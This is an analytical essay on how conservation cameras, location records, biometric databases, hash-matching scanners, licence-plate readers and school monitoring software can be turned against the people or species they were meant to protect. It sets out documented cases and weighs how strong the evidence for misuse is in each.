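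Researchers' categories can fail to distinguish poachers from other people. In Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Sumatra, a camera network recorded tigers, other mammals and "illegal human presence". That label covered armed poachers, bird poachers and people collecting forest products such as plants. A 2018 study in the Terai Arc region of Nepal found that people vandalised cameras largely because nobody had told them what the cameras were for, or what would happen to pictures of them collecting firewood or fodder.

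People can also be punished because of a picture they don't appear in. In Kyrgyzstan, a Snow Leopard Trust camera photographed a man carrying a gun where hunting was banned. The law required the researchers to give the picture to the authorities, and the man's whole community lost its annual conservation bonus. Koustubh Sharma, the trust's science and conservation director, later asked whether the man had received enough warning. Sharma accepts the use of cameras against poaching as long as people know about them in advance, as they do with security cameras in towns.

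Indian reserves are now buying systems designed to detect people. In June 2026, The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026) reported that the state had installed 56 surveillance systems and five drones in five reserves in the project's first phase. The cameras can capture activity up to eight kilometres away. Officials say the software can identify "individuals" and vehicles, which may mean only that it detects when a person is present. In November, Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras* (2026) reported that another reserve was testing cameras that message forest officials when they detect an animal or "suspicious human activity". If the software only detects people, officials would have to supply a rule for what counts as suspicious.

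These projects risk harming villagers, but there are no documented cases so far. In *The Panopticon Forest*, Sahdev (2026) warns that AI surveillance of Indian forests could repeat the colonial exclusion of indigenous communities. During protests against tree felling in the Karjat forest near Mumbai, nature enthusiasts questioned the use of cameras to watch visitors (Mid-Day, *Karjat forest under threat as pumped-storage project plans felling of 32,490 trees*, 2026), but their objections do not show that anyone used the footage against protesters.

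### What the tools do for wildlife

Camera traps have greatly improved conservationists' knowledge of wildlife. Bhartari credits them with changing the value of Corbett, which their evidence suggests has one of the highest tiger numbers in the world. Sharma calls the knowledge gained from them over 25 years unparalleled. Live alerts can also protect people by warning staff when a tiger or an elephant leaves the forest for a village. Open Magazine's *Can AI Stop Human-Wildlife Conflict?* (2026) reported that in August 2026 an Indian parliamentary panel backed AI and drones for this purpose.

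The figures on poaching mostly measure how quickly cameras send alerts, rather than results. TrailGuard AI, a camera that detects tigers and people, sends a notification about 30 seconds after it is triggered. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, an earlier system from Fergus's group emailed an alert within four minutes of detecting a giant pangolin, a heavily poached animal. Fergus also mentions case reports from Uganda and the UK in which cameras recorded poaching and prosecutions followed, but the reports are confidential for security reasons, and he gives no totals.

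In the 2018 survey, 34 percent of researchers thought the ability to photograph people had helped conservation, and 24 percent thought it could make bad outcomes more likely. Only 4.7 percent mentioned help with law enforcement and 3 percent mentioned deterrence, but the question was open-ended, and more might have agreed if asked directly. Kruger National Park in South Africa, one of the first parks to test drones against poachers, stopped using them after a year-long trial. Bhartari was unsure whether Corbett's drones and thermal-camera towers worked better than foot patrols. He said such technologies could be "like gimmicks", convenient to show a visiting minister.

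The case for using cameras to count animals is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to police people. Without public totals, outsiders can't compare the benefit of enforcement with what the women around Corbett lost. Enforcement may still work, since catching even a few poachers could matter a great deal to a species with few animals left.

### Principles, deletion and consent

Few of the critics want to remove the technology. Sandbrook warned in a 2015 article for WILDLABS, an online network for conservation technology, that surveillance tools could harm people, and he called for research and careful regulation instead of a ban. Simlai also wants guidelines and laws. He points out that even the most junior forest staff in India can see camera-trap data, and restricting that access would be an obvious first step against men who share pictures.

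Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*, set out seven principles in 2021. Users should:

1. acknowledge that the tools can affect people;
2. use them only where they are necessary and proportionate to the problem;
3. assess all the likely effects on people;
4. seek consent from those whom the tools may observe or affect;
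5. be transparent and accountable;
6. respect people's rights and vulnerabilities;
7. protect the data.

The second principle applies most directly to repurposing. It requires a clear purpose and a check that no less intrusive method would work, and anyone who wants to use the equipment for something new must repeat this assessment. The paper warns of "surveillance creep", which is function creep in monitoring equipment. It also advises researchers outside government not to routinely hand over data about people. Exceptions include a prior legitimate agreement, a legal warrant and an imminent threat to life.

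This would have helped little at Corbett, where the government ran the cameras. The conservation journal *Oryx* has added the principles to its ethical standards for authors, but those standards don't apply to forest guards who don't publish in it. A preprint, *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026), adapts the seven principles to AI and adds questions for funders, who may have more influence over a reserve than a journal does because they can attach conditions to their money.

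Automatic deletion relies less on good behaviour. Fennell and colleagues tested MegaDetector on 159,272 pictures from a park in British Columbia, of which 74,190 contained people. At a confidence threshold of 90 percent, it found 94.7 percent of the pictures with people and missed about 3,900. Of the pictures it labelled as human, 99 percent did contain people. A lower threshold would miss fewer people but delete more pictures of animals. The researchers chose a high threshold because false alarms would have distorted their counts, but somebody protecting privacy should accept more false alarms. Most of the people in the test were probably hikers on trails, so the detector might do worse with a woman half-hidden by bushes.

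The timing of deletion also matters. If a guard looks through the memory card before anyone runs the software, he can copy whatever he likes. Deleting or blurring images inside the camera would prevent that. Fergus recommends processing pictures on the reserve's own computer so that they don't have to be sent abroad. This protects them from outsiders but not from local staff, such as those who shared the 2017 photograph. Deletion also destroys evidence against poachers, and it would have erased the recordings of the violent husband.

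A software setting can reassure a woman only if she knows what the camera records and believes what she is told, which is one reason to seek consent. Simlai's 2019 report ends with a village on the reserve's northern boundary where residents had agreed to the cameras. A young woman there told him that she sang and danced in front of them, hoping that somebody in the state capital would see her. This is a single case, but the same kind of camera had silenced women elsewhere around the reserve.

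Telling people about the cameras may not prevent interference with them. In the 2018 survey, projects that informed local people suffered about as much interference as those that did not. The comparison does not fairly test consent, because only 12 percent of the researchers who informed people said they had also asked permission, and some may have done so only after trouble started. Sandbrook and colleagues suggest that people may not have believed the stated purpose.

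Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan carnivore ecologist, thinks researchers should not use camera traps on community land at all, even with consent. He told Mongabay India that nobody would agree to strangers placing a camera around their home, and that requests for consent are a "cosmetic" attempt to excuse an intrusion. The northern village is a counterexample to his claim that nobody would agree, but he is right to doubt consent that people feel unable to refuse.

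Another difficulty is deciding who can consent on behalf of a village. Around Corbett, when drone teams asked permission, they asked the headman. Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues note that few women attend most village consultations on conservation, and many of the men Simlai interviewed wanted the cameras because the cameras kept women at home. A village could therefore agree to surveillance through a process that looked fair but left out the people the surveillance would harm most. Conservationists would need to consult women separately and accept a refusal.

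Communities can also run the equipment themselves. Shatsang (2026), in *From hunters to conservationists*, describes how camera traps support the traditional forest protection practised by residents of Shirui, a village in the Indian state of Manipur. Van Gujjars, the community whose women fled from drones at Corbett, now use drones and satellite images to map land the authorities evicted them from, so they can reclaim it under India's Forest Rights Act.

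## Protective records that show attackers where to look

The cameras at Corbett photographed people by accident, but they also recorded where the tigers were, as the reserve intended, and such a record can endanger the tigers too. Protecting a rare animal, a hospital or a refugee usually requires recording where it is or who the person is, and a poacher or a hostile army can use the same record. This misuse doesn't require anyone to reverse a score or retrain a model, because the only difference is who reads the record.

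A protective record adds more danger when its subject is hard to find without it. Suppose a hospital in a war zone faces a 10 percent chance of an accidental strike in a year and a 5 percent chance of a deliberate one. Giving its coordinates to every air force in the area would cut the accidental risk to 2 percent. The two risks add up to 15 percent without sharing, so sharing lowers the total as long as the deliberate risk stays below 13 percent. If hostile pilots already know where the hospital is, they learn nothing new from the coordinates and sharing helps. If they don't know, or if accidents were never the main threat, sharing may do more harm than good.

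### Rare species

In the best-proven wildlife case, plant poachers used records they could get without hacking. In July 2015 a ranger at South Africa's Knersvlakte Nature Reserve searched a Spanish couple's backpacks and found 49 small succulent plants. More than 2,000 others were in their guesthouse room. According to Trellis' *The dark side of digitally tracking endangered species*, they had planned the trip with journal articles describing new species, a digital archive of museum specimens, a citizen-science website and hundreds of GPS positions, apparently downloaded from the internet. Gathering that much information once took dozens of long field trips. The couple accepted a plea bargain and paid a $160,000 fine.

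Collectors and dealers also use scientific papers to find rare reptiles and amphibians. A paper that describes a new species traditionally says where it lives, and dealers used one such paper from 2002 as a "roadmap" to a rare newt in Laos, according to Mongabay's *The dark side of new species discovery*. In Live Science's *For Rare-Species Poachers, Scientific Journals Are Treasure Maps*, a gecko researcher said collectors had used the locations in his papers too. *Do not publish* (Lindenmayer and Scheele, 2017) counts more than 20 newly described reptile species that poachers have targeted. Lindenmayer and Scheele's own research permits required them to upload sightings of the endangered pink-tailed worm-lizard to a public atlas, and soon afterwards farmers caught people trespassing to look for the lizard.

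For most of these species, the evidence is that poaching followed publication. This does not show how much publishing the location mattered, because a description also tells collectors that a desirable animal exists. One case suggests the location does matter. In 2011 Tim Davenport of the Wildlife Conservation Society described a new viper from a small Tanzanian forest without saying where the forest was. He has since seen the snake advertised online, but whenever he followed up, the seller was passing off a common species.

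The evidence on tracking tags is weaker. *Troubling issues at the frontier of animal tracking for conservation and management* (Cooke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) reports that Western Australia used scientists' tagging data to find and kill white sharks. The government had access because it required the data as a condition of research permits. In December 2014 it ordered the capture of a tagged shark near Perth. According to a Guardian report reproduced by ICSF, a fishworkers' organisation, a senior fisheries official said it was misinformed to suggest that tagging data would decide culls. But his department's statement said it set the capture gear because daytime detections had increased.

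The hunt for tagged sharks is therefore well documented, but it is unclear whether officials killed any. The Inertia reported that that shark escaped into deeper water. Trellis adds that officials used a boat-mounted detector to hunt tagged sharks in 2015 and that at least one shark died, though nobody confirmed that it was tagged. The officials said they were protecting swimmers, so people will disagree about whether this was misuse, but the researchers had not tagged the sharks for this purpose.

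The most famous case of "cyber poaching" was only an attempt. National Geographic (2013) reported that in July 2013 somebody tried to get into the email account of the scientist who ran tiger monitoring at India's Panna reserve. His inbox held the encrypted position of a collared tiger. Trellis says the hackers "apparently" succeeded, but Business Insider's *Poachers Are Trying To Hack GPS Collars Of Endangered Species* reports that the server blocked them, and Cooke and colleagues also call the attempt unsuccessful. Nobody knows who tried to get in or whether they were after the tiger, and many people try to break into email accounts for other reasons.

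Other claims about the misuse of tags are fears rather than confirmed cases. Hunters have exchanged tips on picking up the radio signals of Yellowstone's collared wolves, but nobody has caught one doing it. Banff National Park in Canada banned receivers that pick up tag signals, but because of photographers, not poachers. Cooke and colleagues also warn of "telemetry terrorism", in which saboteurs flood a study with duplicate tags, and concede that it may seem far-fetched. Researchers and tag makers have reasons to keep quiet about abuse, so the true number of cases may be higher. Still, stealing a tag's position usually requires defeating encryption, which is harder than using a search engine as the succulent poachers did.

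### Blurring the coordinates

Most defences for wildlife data make locations less exact. *Impact of obscured data on species distribution models* describes how iNaturalist, a citizen-science site, replaces a sensitive location with a random point in a cell measuring 0.2 by 0.2 degrees, or about 22 by 22 kilometres near the equator. According to Wildlife Insights' *What is a sensitive species?*, the camera-trap platform reduces the precision of coordinates to 0.1 degree, about 11 kilometres, and hides location names.

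Blurring a species' location gives much less protection if its habitat is predictable than if it could be anywhere in the cell. If a plant grows only on white quartz, and quartz covers 1 percent of the cell, a collector with a geological map has to search only about five square kilometres. This supports Lindenmayer and Scheele's advice to withhold detailed habitat descriptions as well as coordinates. They would withhold the most for species with a high market price, give only broad locations where the risk is moderate, and publish everything where it is low.

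Secrecy can also harm conservation. Replacing exact locations with random points gives researchers worse data for modelling where a species can live, and campaigners need exact records to show that a planned mine would destroy a habitat. Tulloch and colleagues argue in *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits* that people who withhold locations often ignore the benefits of publishing them. Tulloch told the University of Queensland (2018) that researchers should first ask whether poaching or disturbance is a real threat that nobody can manage. If it is, they could still publish locations in 100-kilometre squares. Habitat loss threatens many species, and hiding their locations from poachers does not prevent it.

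Another option is to give exact data only to people who ask and qualify. In *Despite Potential Risks African Elephants Do Not Always Avoid Mountaineering*, Teixeira, van der Westhuizen and Shrader withheld the elephants' positions because of poachers but offered the data under a signed agreement. This approach depends on checking who is asking, and many researchers told Trellis that people posing as biologists had asked them for data on rare species. Automatic restriction is now common enough that Kaehrle, Jackson and Eschenfelder (2025), in *Communicating Biodiversity Data Restriction Rationales*, could study 43 databases that use it. A surprising number of these databases included few reasons for their restrictions, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a species needs hiding.

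### The Syrian hospital list

A hospital must share its exact location if the purpose is to stop a pilot from bombing it. In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up a "deconfliction" system in Syria to exchange information that would keep military operations away from aid work. Aid groups could submit the coordinates of their sites, and OCHA forwarded them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. OCHA did not send them to the Syrian government because it expected Russia, Syria's ally, to do that.

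Many medical groups in rebel-held areas were wary of the system. Twelve organisations with 60 clinics joined in April 2018, saying they did not trust Syria or Russia to obey the law but hoped the list would deter attacks, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Others had less choice. The head of the health directorate in Idlib, the last opposition-held province, told the New York Times that many donors would not support a clinic unless it joined. Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted the newspaper's investigation as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*.

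When Syrian and Russian forces attacked the Idlib region in late April 2019, they hit listed hospitals. *Russia Is Bombing Syrian Hospitals* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that The New York Times obtained recordings of Russian pilots confirming strikes on four listed hospitals that May. By the end of the year, The New York Times had identified 182 listed sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics. Both governments denied attacking medical sites.

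Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, asked the Security Council in May 2019 why a hospital would want to share its location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". He pointed out that many listed sites other than hospitals had not been attacked. This is good evidence that the attackers were choosing hospitals, but it does not show where they got the coordinates.

Other evidence suggests that the attackers often did not need the list. An official at the Syrian American Medical Society gave The Century Foundation details of 25 attacks on health care in the first weeks of the offensive. He marked ten as attacks on listed sites, and UN investigators later found that an eleventh site had also been listed. The other 14 attacks were apparently on unlisted targets. Aid workers also told the New York Times that they assumed Russian and Syrian forces could find hospitals on their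 own.

Errors in the list can help show whether attackers relied on it. The newspaper found that supporters of a hospital bombed in May 2019 had submitted coordinates for an unrelated structure about 765 metres to the north. A pilot who relied on the list would have hit that structure instead. Planners could have used the entry as a lead and looked for the hospital on satellite images, but the coordinates alone cannot explain the strike.

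In August 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a Board of Inquiry into seven incidents, most of them attacks. Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reproduces long extracts from the published summary of April 2020. The Board found that:

- OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for the Rakaya and Kafr Nabutha health centres and a child-protection centre in Ariha, and all three later suffered damage in attacks.
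- The Syrian government had "highly probably" carried out the Rakaya strike, and the government or its allies the one at Ariha, but the evidence was not conclusive. For Kafr Nabutha it called their responsibility plausible.
- Armed opposition groups or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably shelled a Palestinian refugee camp near Aleppo, killing 11 people. OCHA had sent that camp's details only to the coalition and Turkey.
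- It was unclear whether the Syrian government had ever received the list.

The Board did not determine whether anyone had used the list to choose targets. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* criticizes the investigators for not trying to find out. The centre thinks there is strong evidence that the list helped attackers. It cites the doctor who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, who believes the hospital survived because he refused to share its coordinates. But this is a single case, and the hospital might have survived even if he had shared them.

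**Nobody has publicly shown that Syrian or Russian forces used the list for targeting.** Public evidence does show that attackers hit hospitals whose locations Russia had received, so the list failed to protect them. To test whether the list guided attacks, investigators would need targeting files, or a comparison of how often attackers hit listed and unlisted hospitals of similar size and distance from the front. The Idlib health director said that bombing became more frequent and more precise after his hospitals joined, but the offensive was also intensifying.

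The reforms have mostly dealt with accuracy. One aid group had submitted wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites, which partly supported Russian complaints that the list was unreliable. Since September 2019 OCHA has mapped each site, asked the aid group to confirm it, and requested an acknowledgement from the armies. A group can also ask OCHA to notify only certain parties. The Board wanted OCHA to notify everyone, including the Syrian government, unless a group objected for security reasons. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre replied that this would send more information to the party suspected of misusing it.

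Each position makes sense for a different kind of attacker. An air force that wants to avoid a clinic needs its coordinates. In Yemen, where OCHA had registered 64,000 sites by late 2018, compared with 778 in Syria, Lowcock said that the system had largely spared aid work from accidental harm. If an air force wants to destroy a clinic, the main benefit of listing it is that the attackers cannot later claim ignorance, which some Syrian aid workers said was their only remaining hope. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, thought that such lists could work if loud and reliable investigations followed every strike. Guterres said that the question of which parties should receive the information was complex, and later appointed Egeland to chair a United Nations panel on the system.

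### Refugees and Afghan soldiers

Fingerprint records can identify people even after they flee. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, along with photographs, thumbprints and other details, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. The UN refugee agency had helped collect the data while registering refugees for the cards they needed to receive aid. Myanmar's army had driven most of them out in 2017, and by the time of the report it had seized full control of the government.

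Twenty-three of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had told them only about aid when they registered. The refugee agency denied wrongdoing and said that staff had explained the purposes, asked separately for consent to share data with Myanmar, and told refugees that they would get the card either way. The transfer is well documented, and the dispute is about consent. Human Rights Watch did not report that Myanmar had used the files to harm anyone, though some refugees hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them to return.

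In Afghanistan the records changed hands because the state collapsed. In August 2021 The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices for scanning irises and fingerprints. MIT Technology Review argued that a payroll database was more dangerous than the devices. The Afghan government had built it with American money to stop officers from collecting pay for soldiers who did not exist. Its roughly half a million records on soldiers and police also listed their relatives and the elders who had vouched for each recruit. A Pentagon spokesman told the magazine that the United States had acted to keep sensitive data from the Taliban and that the data was not at risk of misuse.

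The danger was foreseeable, because journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were using biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces on buses, and then killing them. But those reports concern earlier equipment, and it is much harder to show that the Taliban used an abandoned database to find a particular victim after August 2021, because they could also have identified a former soldier through neighbours or paper files.

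### Collecting less and marking systems openly

The most reliable protection is to keep no central record that can be stolen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a biometrics policy in 2019 that lets aid recipients carry their biometric data on a card, so the organisation need not keep it in a database. The card can still prove that its holder is entitled to food, and a thief would have to steal the cards one at a time. Cards do not work for every purpose. Payroll fraud is easiest to catch by comparing all the soldiers' records with one another, and the ICRC cannot reunite families without storing who is looking for whom. In January 2022, the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed the data of more than 515,000 people, many separated from their families by war, migration or disaster.

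The ICRC has also been working on a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross painted on a hospital roof. Software would attach a verifiable mark to the servers and networks of medical and humanitarian organisations, so that a military hacker could recognise and avoid them. In a 2022 report on the idea, the ICRC acknowledged that such a mark could expose the systems that carry it. An attacker could scan the internet for emblems and get a list of hospitals. The counterargument is that capable attackers can usually identify a hospital's network already, from its name or its traffic.

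The designs try to limit this risk by letting an organisation remove its emblem when it judges the emblem too dangerous, and by requiring that anyone can check for it without revealing that they are about to attack. Otherwise, a military hacker would have a reason not to look. A cryptographic signature is meant to stop armies from putting the emblem on their own systems.

In October 2024, an international conference of governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue this work. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems. Even if the group finished a standard, states would still have to recognise the mark in law, for example by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I.

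The emblem should help most against accidents, such as malicious software that spreads from a military network into a hospital. It probably would not have protected the ICRC in 2022, because the hackers had written code specifically for its servers and so already knew whose systems they were attacking.

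## Detection systems extended to new targets

Detection systems also rely on lists, such as those of banned images or stolen cars. Unlike the Syrian hospital list and the Afghan payroll, which became dangerous because of who might read them, these lists are risky because somebody might add new targets. In the United States, a police force that uses one company's roadside cameras can start looking for immigrants' vehicles by choosing one more item in a drop-down menu.

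### Matching known files and judging new ones

One kind of detector looks for copies of known files using hashes, short strings of digits that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, so a detector that uses this kind finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like. As *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) explains, it shows whether two images have essentially the same content without strictly comparing their pixels. A resized copy gets a hash close to the original's.

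A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 64 digits. The distance d between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. If h(x) is the hash of picture x, L is the list of hashes to look for, and t is the largest distance that counts as a match, the software flags x when

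d(h(x), y) ≤ t for at least one hash y in L

This rule works the same way whatever the pictures show. If the list L contains hashes of child abuse images, the software finds copies of those images. Somebody could make it find copies of a protest photograph too by adding that photograph's hash to the list, which would change the purpose of the system without changing the code. Companies already use perceptual hashing to find copyright infringement as well as child abuse images.

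Companies also have trouble checking what is on the list. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in many countries, so companies receive only the hashes from a few organisations with legal permission to keep the images, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. Different pictures can also have the same hash, by chance or because an attacker has altered one, so *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checks when the stakes are high.

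*CaseLinker* (2026) notes that matching is effective for known images but cannot find new ones. To find new material, developers train a classifier on examples of what they want to detect and of harmless material. Retraining a classifier for a new target usually takes new examples, which is more work than adding a hash. But what a classifier flags is also less clearly defined, because it has to classify files that nobody has looked at.

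### Apple's plan to scan photos

Internet companies have long scanned files users upload to their servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and recipient can read a message. Client-side scanning gets around the encryption by checking files on the user's device.

In August 2021 Apple proposed the first such system for large-scale use outside China. An iPhone would compare photos with hashes of known child abuse images if its owner had turned on iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. Apple built in several safeguards:

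- The list would include a hash only if child-protection organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it.
- Apple would learn of the matches only once a device had about 30 of them.
- A second, secret hash function on Apple's servers would recheck those matches.
- An Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies before anyone reported the user.

The threshold of 30 gives strong protection against chance errors. If each innocent photo had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, someone with 20,000 photos would get two false matches on average. A threshold of one would flag about 86 percent of such people. The chance of 30 or more false matches is less than one in a trillion trillion, provided the errors are independent. They would not be independent if an attacker sent someone dozens of doctored pictures. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers recovered an early version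 of Apple's hash function, and others later published tools for making different images with the same hash.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a paper by fourteen computer security researchers, argued that these safeguards did not solve the main problem, because Apple could lower the threshold or relax the two-jurisdiction rule under pressure. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also submit the same hashes. Apple had given in to governments before, for example by moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control. And because the list is secret, users might never learn that somebody had added to it.

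They also described a covert attack in which somebody could alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a political photograph, then submit it to the child-protection organisation, which would add the hash to the list in good faith. This would be difficult under Apple's design, because one photograph would not reach the threshold and the human reviewer would see a political picture instead of abuse. An open order from a government seems a more realistic danger, since the government could change the list, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions together.

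The closest precedent in the paper is Green Dam, software that China ordered for all new PCs in 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. This shows that a government has used child-friendly filtering as a cover for political surveillance. It does not show an abuse-image list gradually growing to include dissent. **For systems like Apple's, that extension remains a forecast.**

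Apple delayed its system for detecting child abuse images in iCloud and had dropped it by December 2022. In August 2023 Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-protection campaign Heat Initiative, asked the company to revive it. She argued that the system could have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud, and that detection respects the privacy of the survivors they show. Apple (2023) replied that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity.

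Gardner's argument is strong because the harm to survivors is already happening, while political misuse of Apple's system was only a possibility. Apple's plan would have had limited benefit, though, because it covered only known images and an offender could have avoided it by turning off iCloud Photos. Apple has instead expanded a feature that detects nudity in children's messages and warns the child. The analysis stays on the device and Apple does not see the content, so the feature would be much less useful to authorities who wanted to repurpose it.

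### The European Union's negotiations

The European Union is negotiating a law on child sexual abuse material that critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary regulation, valid until 3 April 2028, lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted content.

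The remaining dispute is partly about which kind of detector companies may use. Known images can be found by matching alone. Finding new images, or detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual abuse, requires a classifier or keyword filter that scans everybody's pictures or conversations. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same article, summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable on the talks. At least nine member states wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while the European Parliament wanted to limit it to known images and to specific users, with advance approval.

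Supporters of the broader version argue that children need protection from abuse that nobody has catalogued yet. Spain's delegate mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from scanning widely. Opponents doubt that mass scanning without suspicion is proportionate, and nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against it, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer is a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law.

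A round of talks in late September ended without a deal on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported that they still disagreed on important points. None of the three proposed targets is political speech, but each step from known images towards conversations would make it harder for an outsider to check whether the system was searching only for abuse.

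### Licence-plate readers

The best-documented extensions involve cars. A licence-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, stores the time and place, and compares the plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. Police can search the stored records later. Flock, whose cameras some Texas school districts use, has installed more than 120,000 of them across the United States. Its chief executive credits the cameras with detecting over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in a single month (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*).

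The simplest way to extend a license plate reader to new targets is to change its hotlist. The FBI distributes lists on topics such as stolen vehicles and missing people. One of them, "Immigration Violator", comes entirely from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used records requests to show that several police forces had selected this list in Flock's menu. One was the force in Sparks, Nevada, whose own public policy prohibits using the cameras for immigration enforcement. Flock said the alerts go to local police and not to ICE, but officers can pass them on.

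State and local police also searched stored camera data more than 4,000 times for immigration-related reasons between June 2024 and May 2025, according to the magazine Reason, which cites records that the news site 404 Media obtained from one Illinois police department. In Washington State, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2025) found that at least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have reached the networks of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Range Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* reports that more than 700 searches of Spokane County's cameras in the first half of 2025 listed only "ICE" as the reason.

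These logs are strong evidence of why officers ran the searches, because the officers recorded the reasons themselves. Whether the searches were harmful depends partly on one's view of immigration enforcement, but in several places they went against commitments made to residents in local law or policy.

A more contentious search took place in Texas on 9 May 2025, when a sergeant in Johnson County searched for a woman's car and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". He first searched the previous week's records from 17,684 cameras, then a month's records from 83,345 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. The sheriff told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death, and Flock insisted that deputies were looking for a missing person, not a suspect.

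Court and police records that EFF obtained contradict much of this account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus" after her partner reported the abortion, which had taken place about two weeks earlier. The lead detective swore in an affidavit that they had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, and that prosecutors said no. The detective did not mention worried relatives there. The sergeant wrote that he was checking on her welfare because of blood at the house, but he wrote this almost a month later, after the search had become national news. His motive is uncertain, but the records show that police searched for her while investigating her abortion. The partner was later charged over an assault on her that, by her account, took place within an hour of the abortion.

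Some officers had no official purpose for their searches. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers to track people, including girlfriends and ex-wives. Some had already been charged or convicted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). In Georgia, prosecutors charged a police chief with stalking after he searched his ex-girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. More accurate cameras would not have helped her, because the system was already reading the right plate.

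### School monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2023 one such program, Gaggle, flagged a message from a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who had joked with friends about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her that morning. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports that she spent the night in jail and that a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers also strip-searched her.

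The software had brought a possible threat to adults' attention, roughly as its makers intended. But a Tennessee law passed that year changed the action that followed, by requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the software was meant to help staff intervene before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

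Figures from two other districts show why the response to an alert matters. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. Over 200 of those false alarms came from homework. A school counsellor might accept that error rate, because a mistaken alert leads only to a short conversation and officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats. That rate is much harder to defend when an alert brings a police officer. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved lives, but the published figures don't show how many were necessary.

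Monitoring can also expose the pupils it is meant to protect. When reporters asked schools in Vancouver, Washington, for records of Gaggle alerts, officials accidentally sent links to screenshots that anybody could open without a password, according to New West Record. Pupils had written about suicide attempts and other intimate matters. Newsday reports that the records may have outed at least six LGBTQ pupils to school officials. These are security failures and side effects, since nobody had given the software a new purpose, but they came from the same collection of private writing.

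### Screening foreign students' speech

Governments check visa holders to keep out people who might be dangerous. In March 2025 the journalist Marc Caputo reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent supporters of Hamas. Officials told him it would be negligent to ignore public information. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had revoked perhaps more than 300 visas, and that the government had admitted students to study, not to become activists who disrupt campuses.

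AI's part in the revocations is not well documented, although the revocations themselves are. At a trial in July 2025 over the deportation of pro-Palestinian academics, an official from Homeland Security Investigations said that analysts preparing reports on protesters had worked through about 5,000 names. He said most came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it considers hostile to Israel. This resembles a hotlist more than a classifier, because outsiders had already chosen whom to look at.

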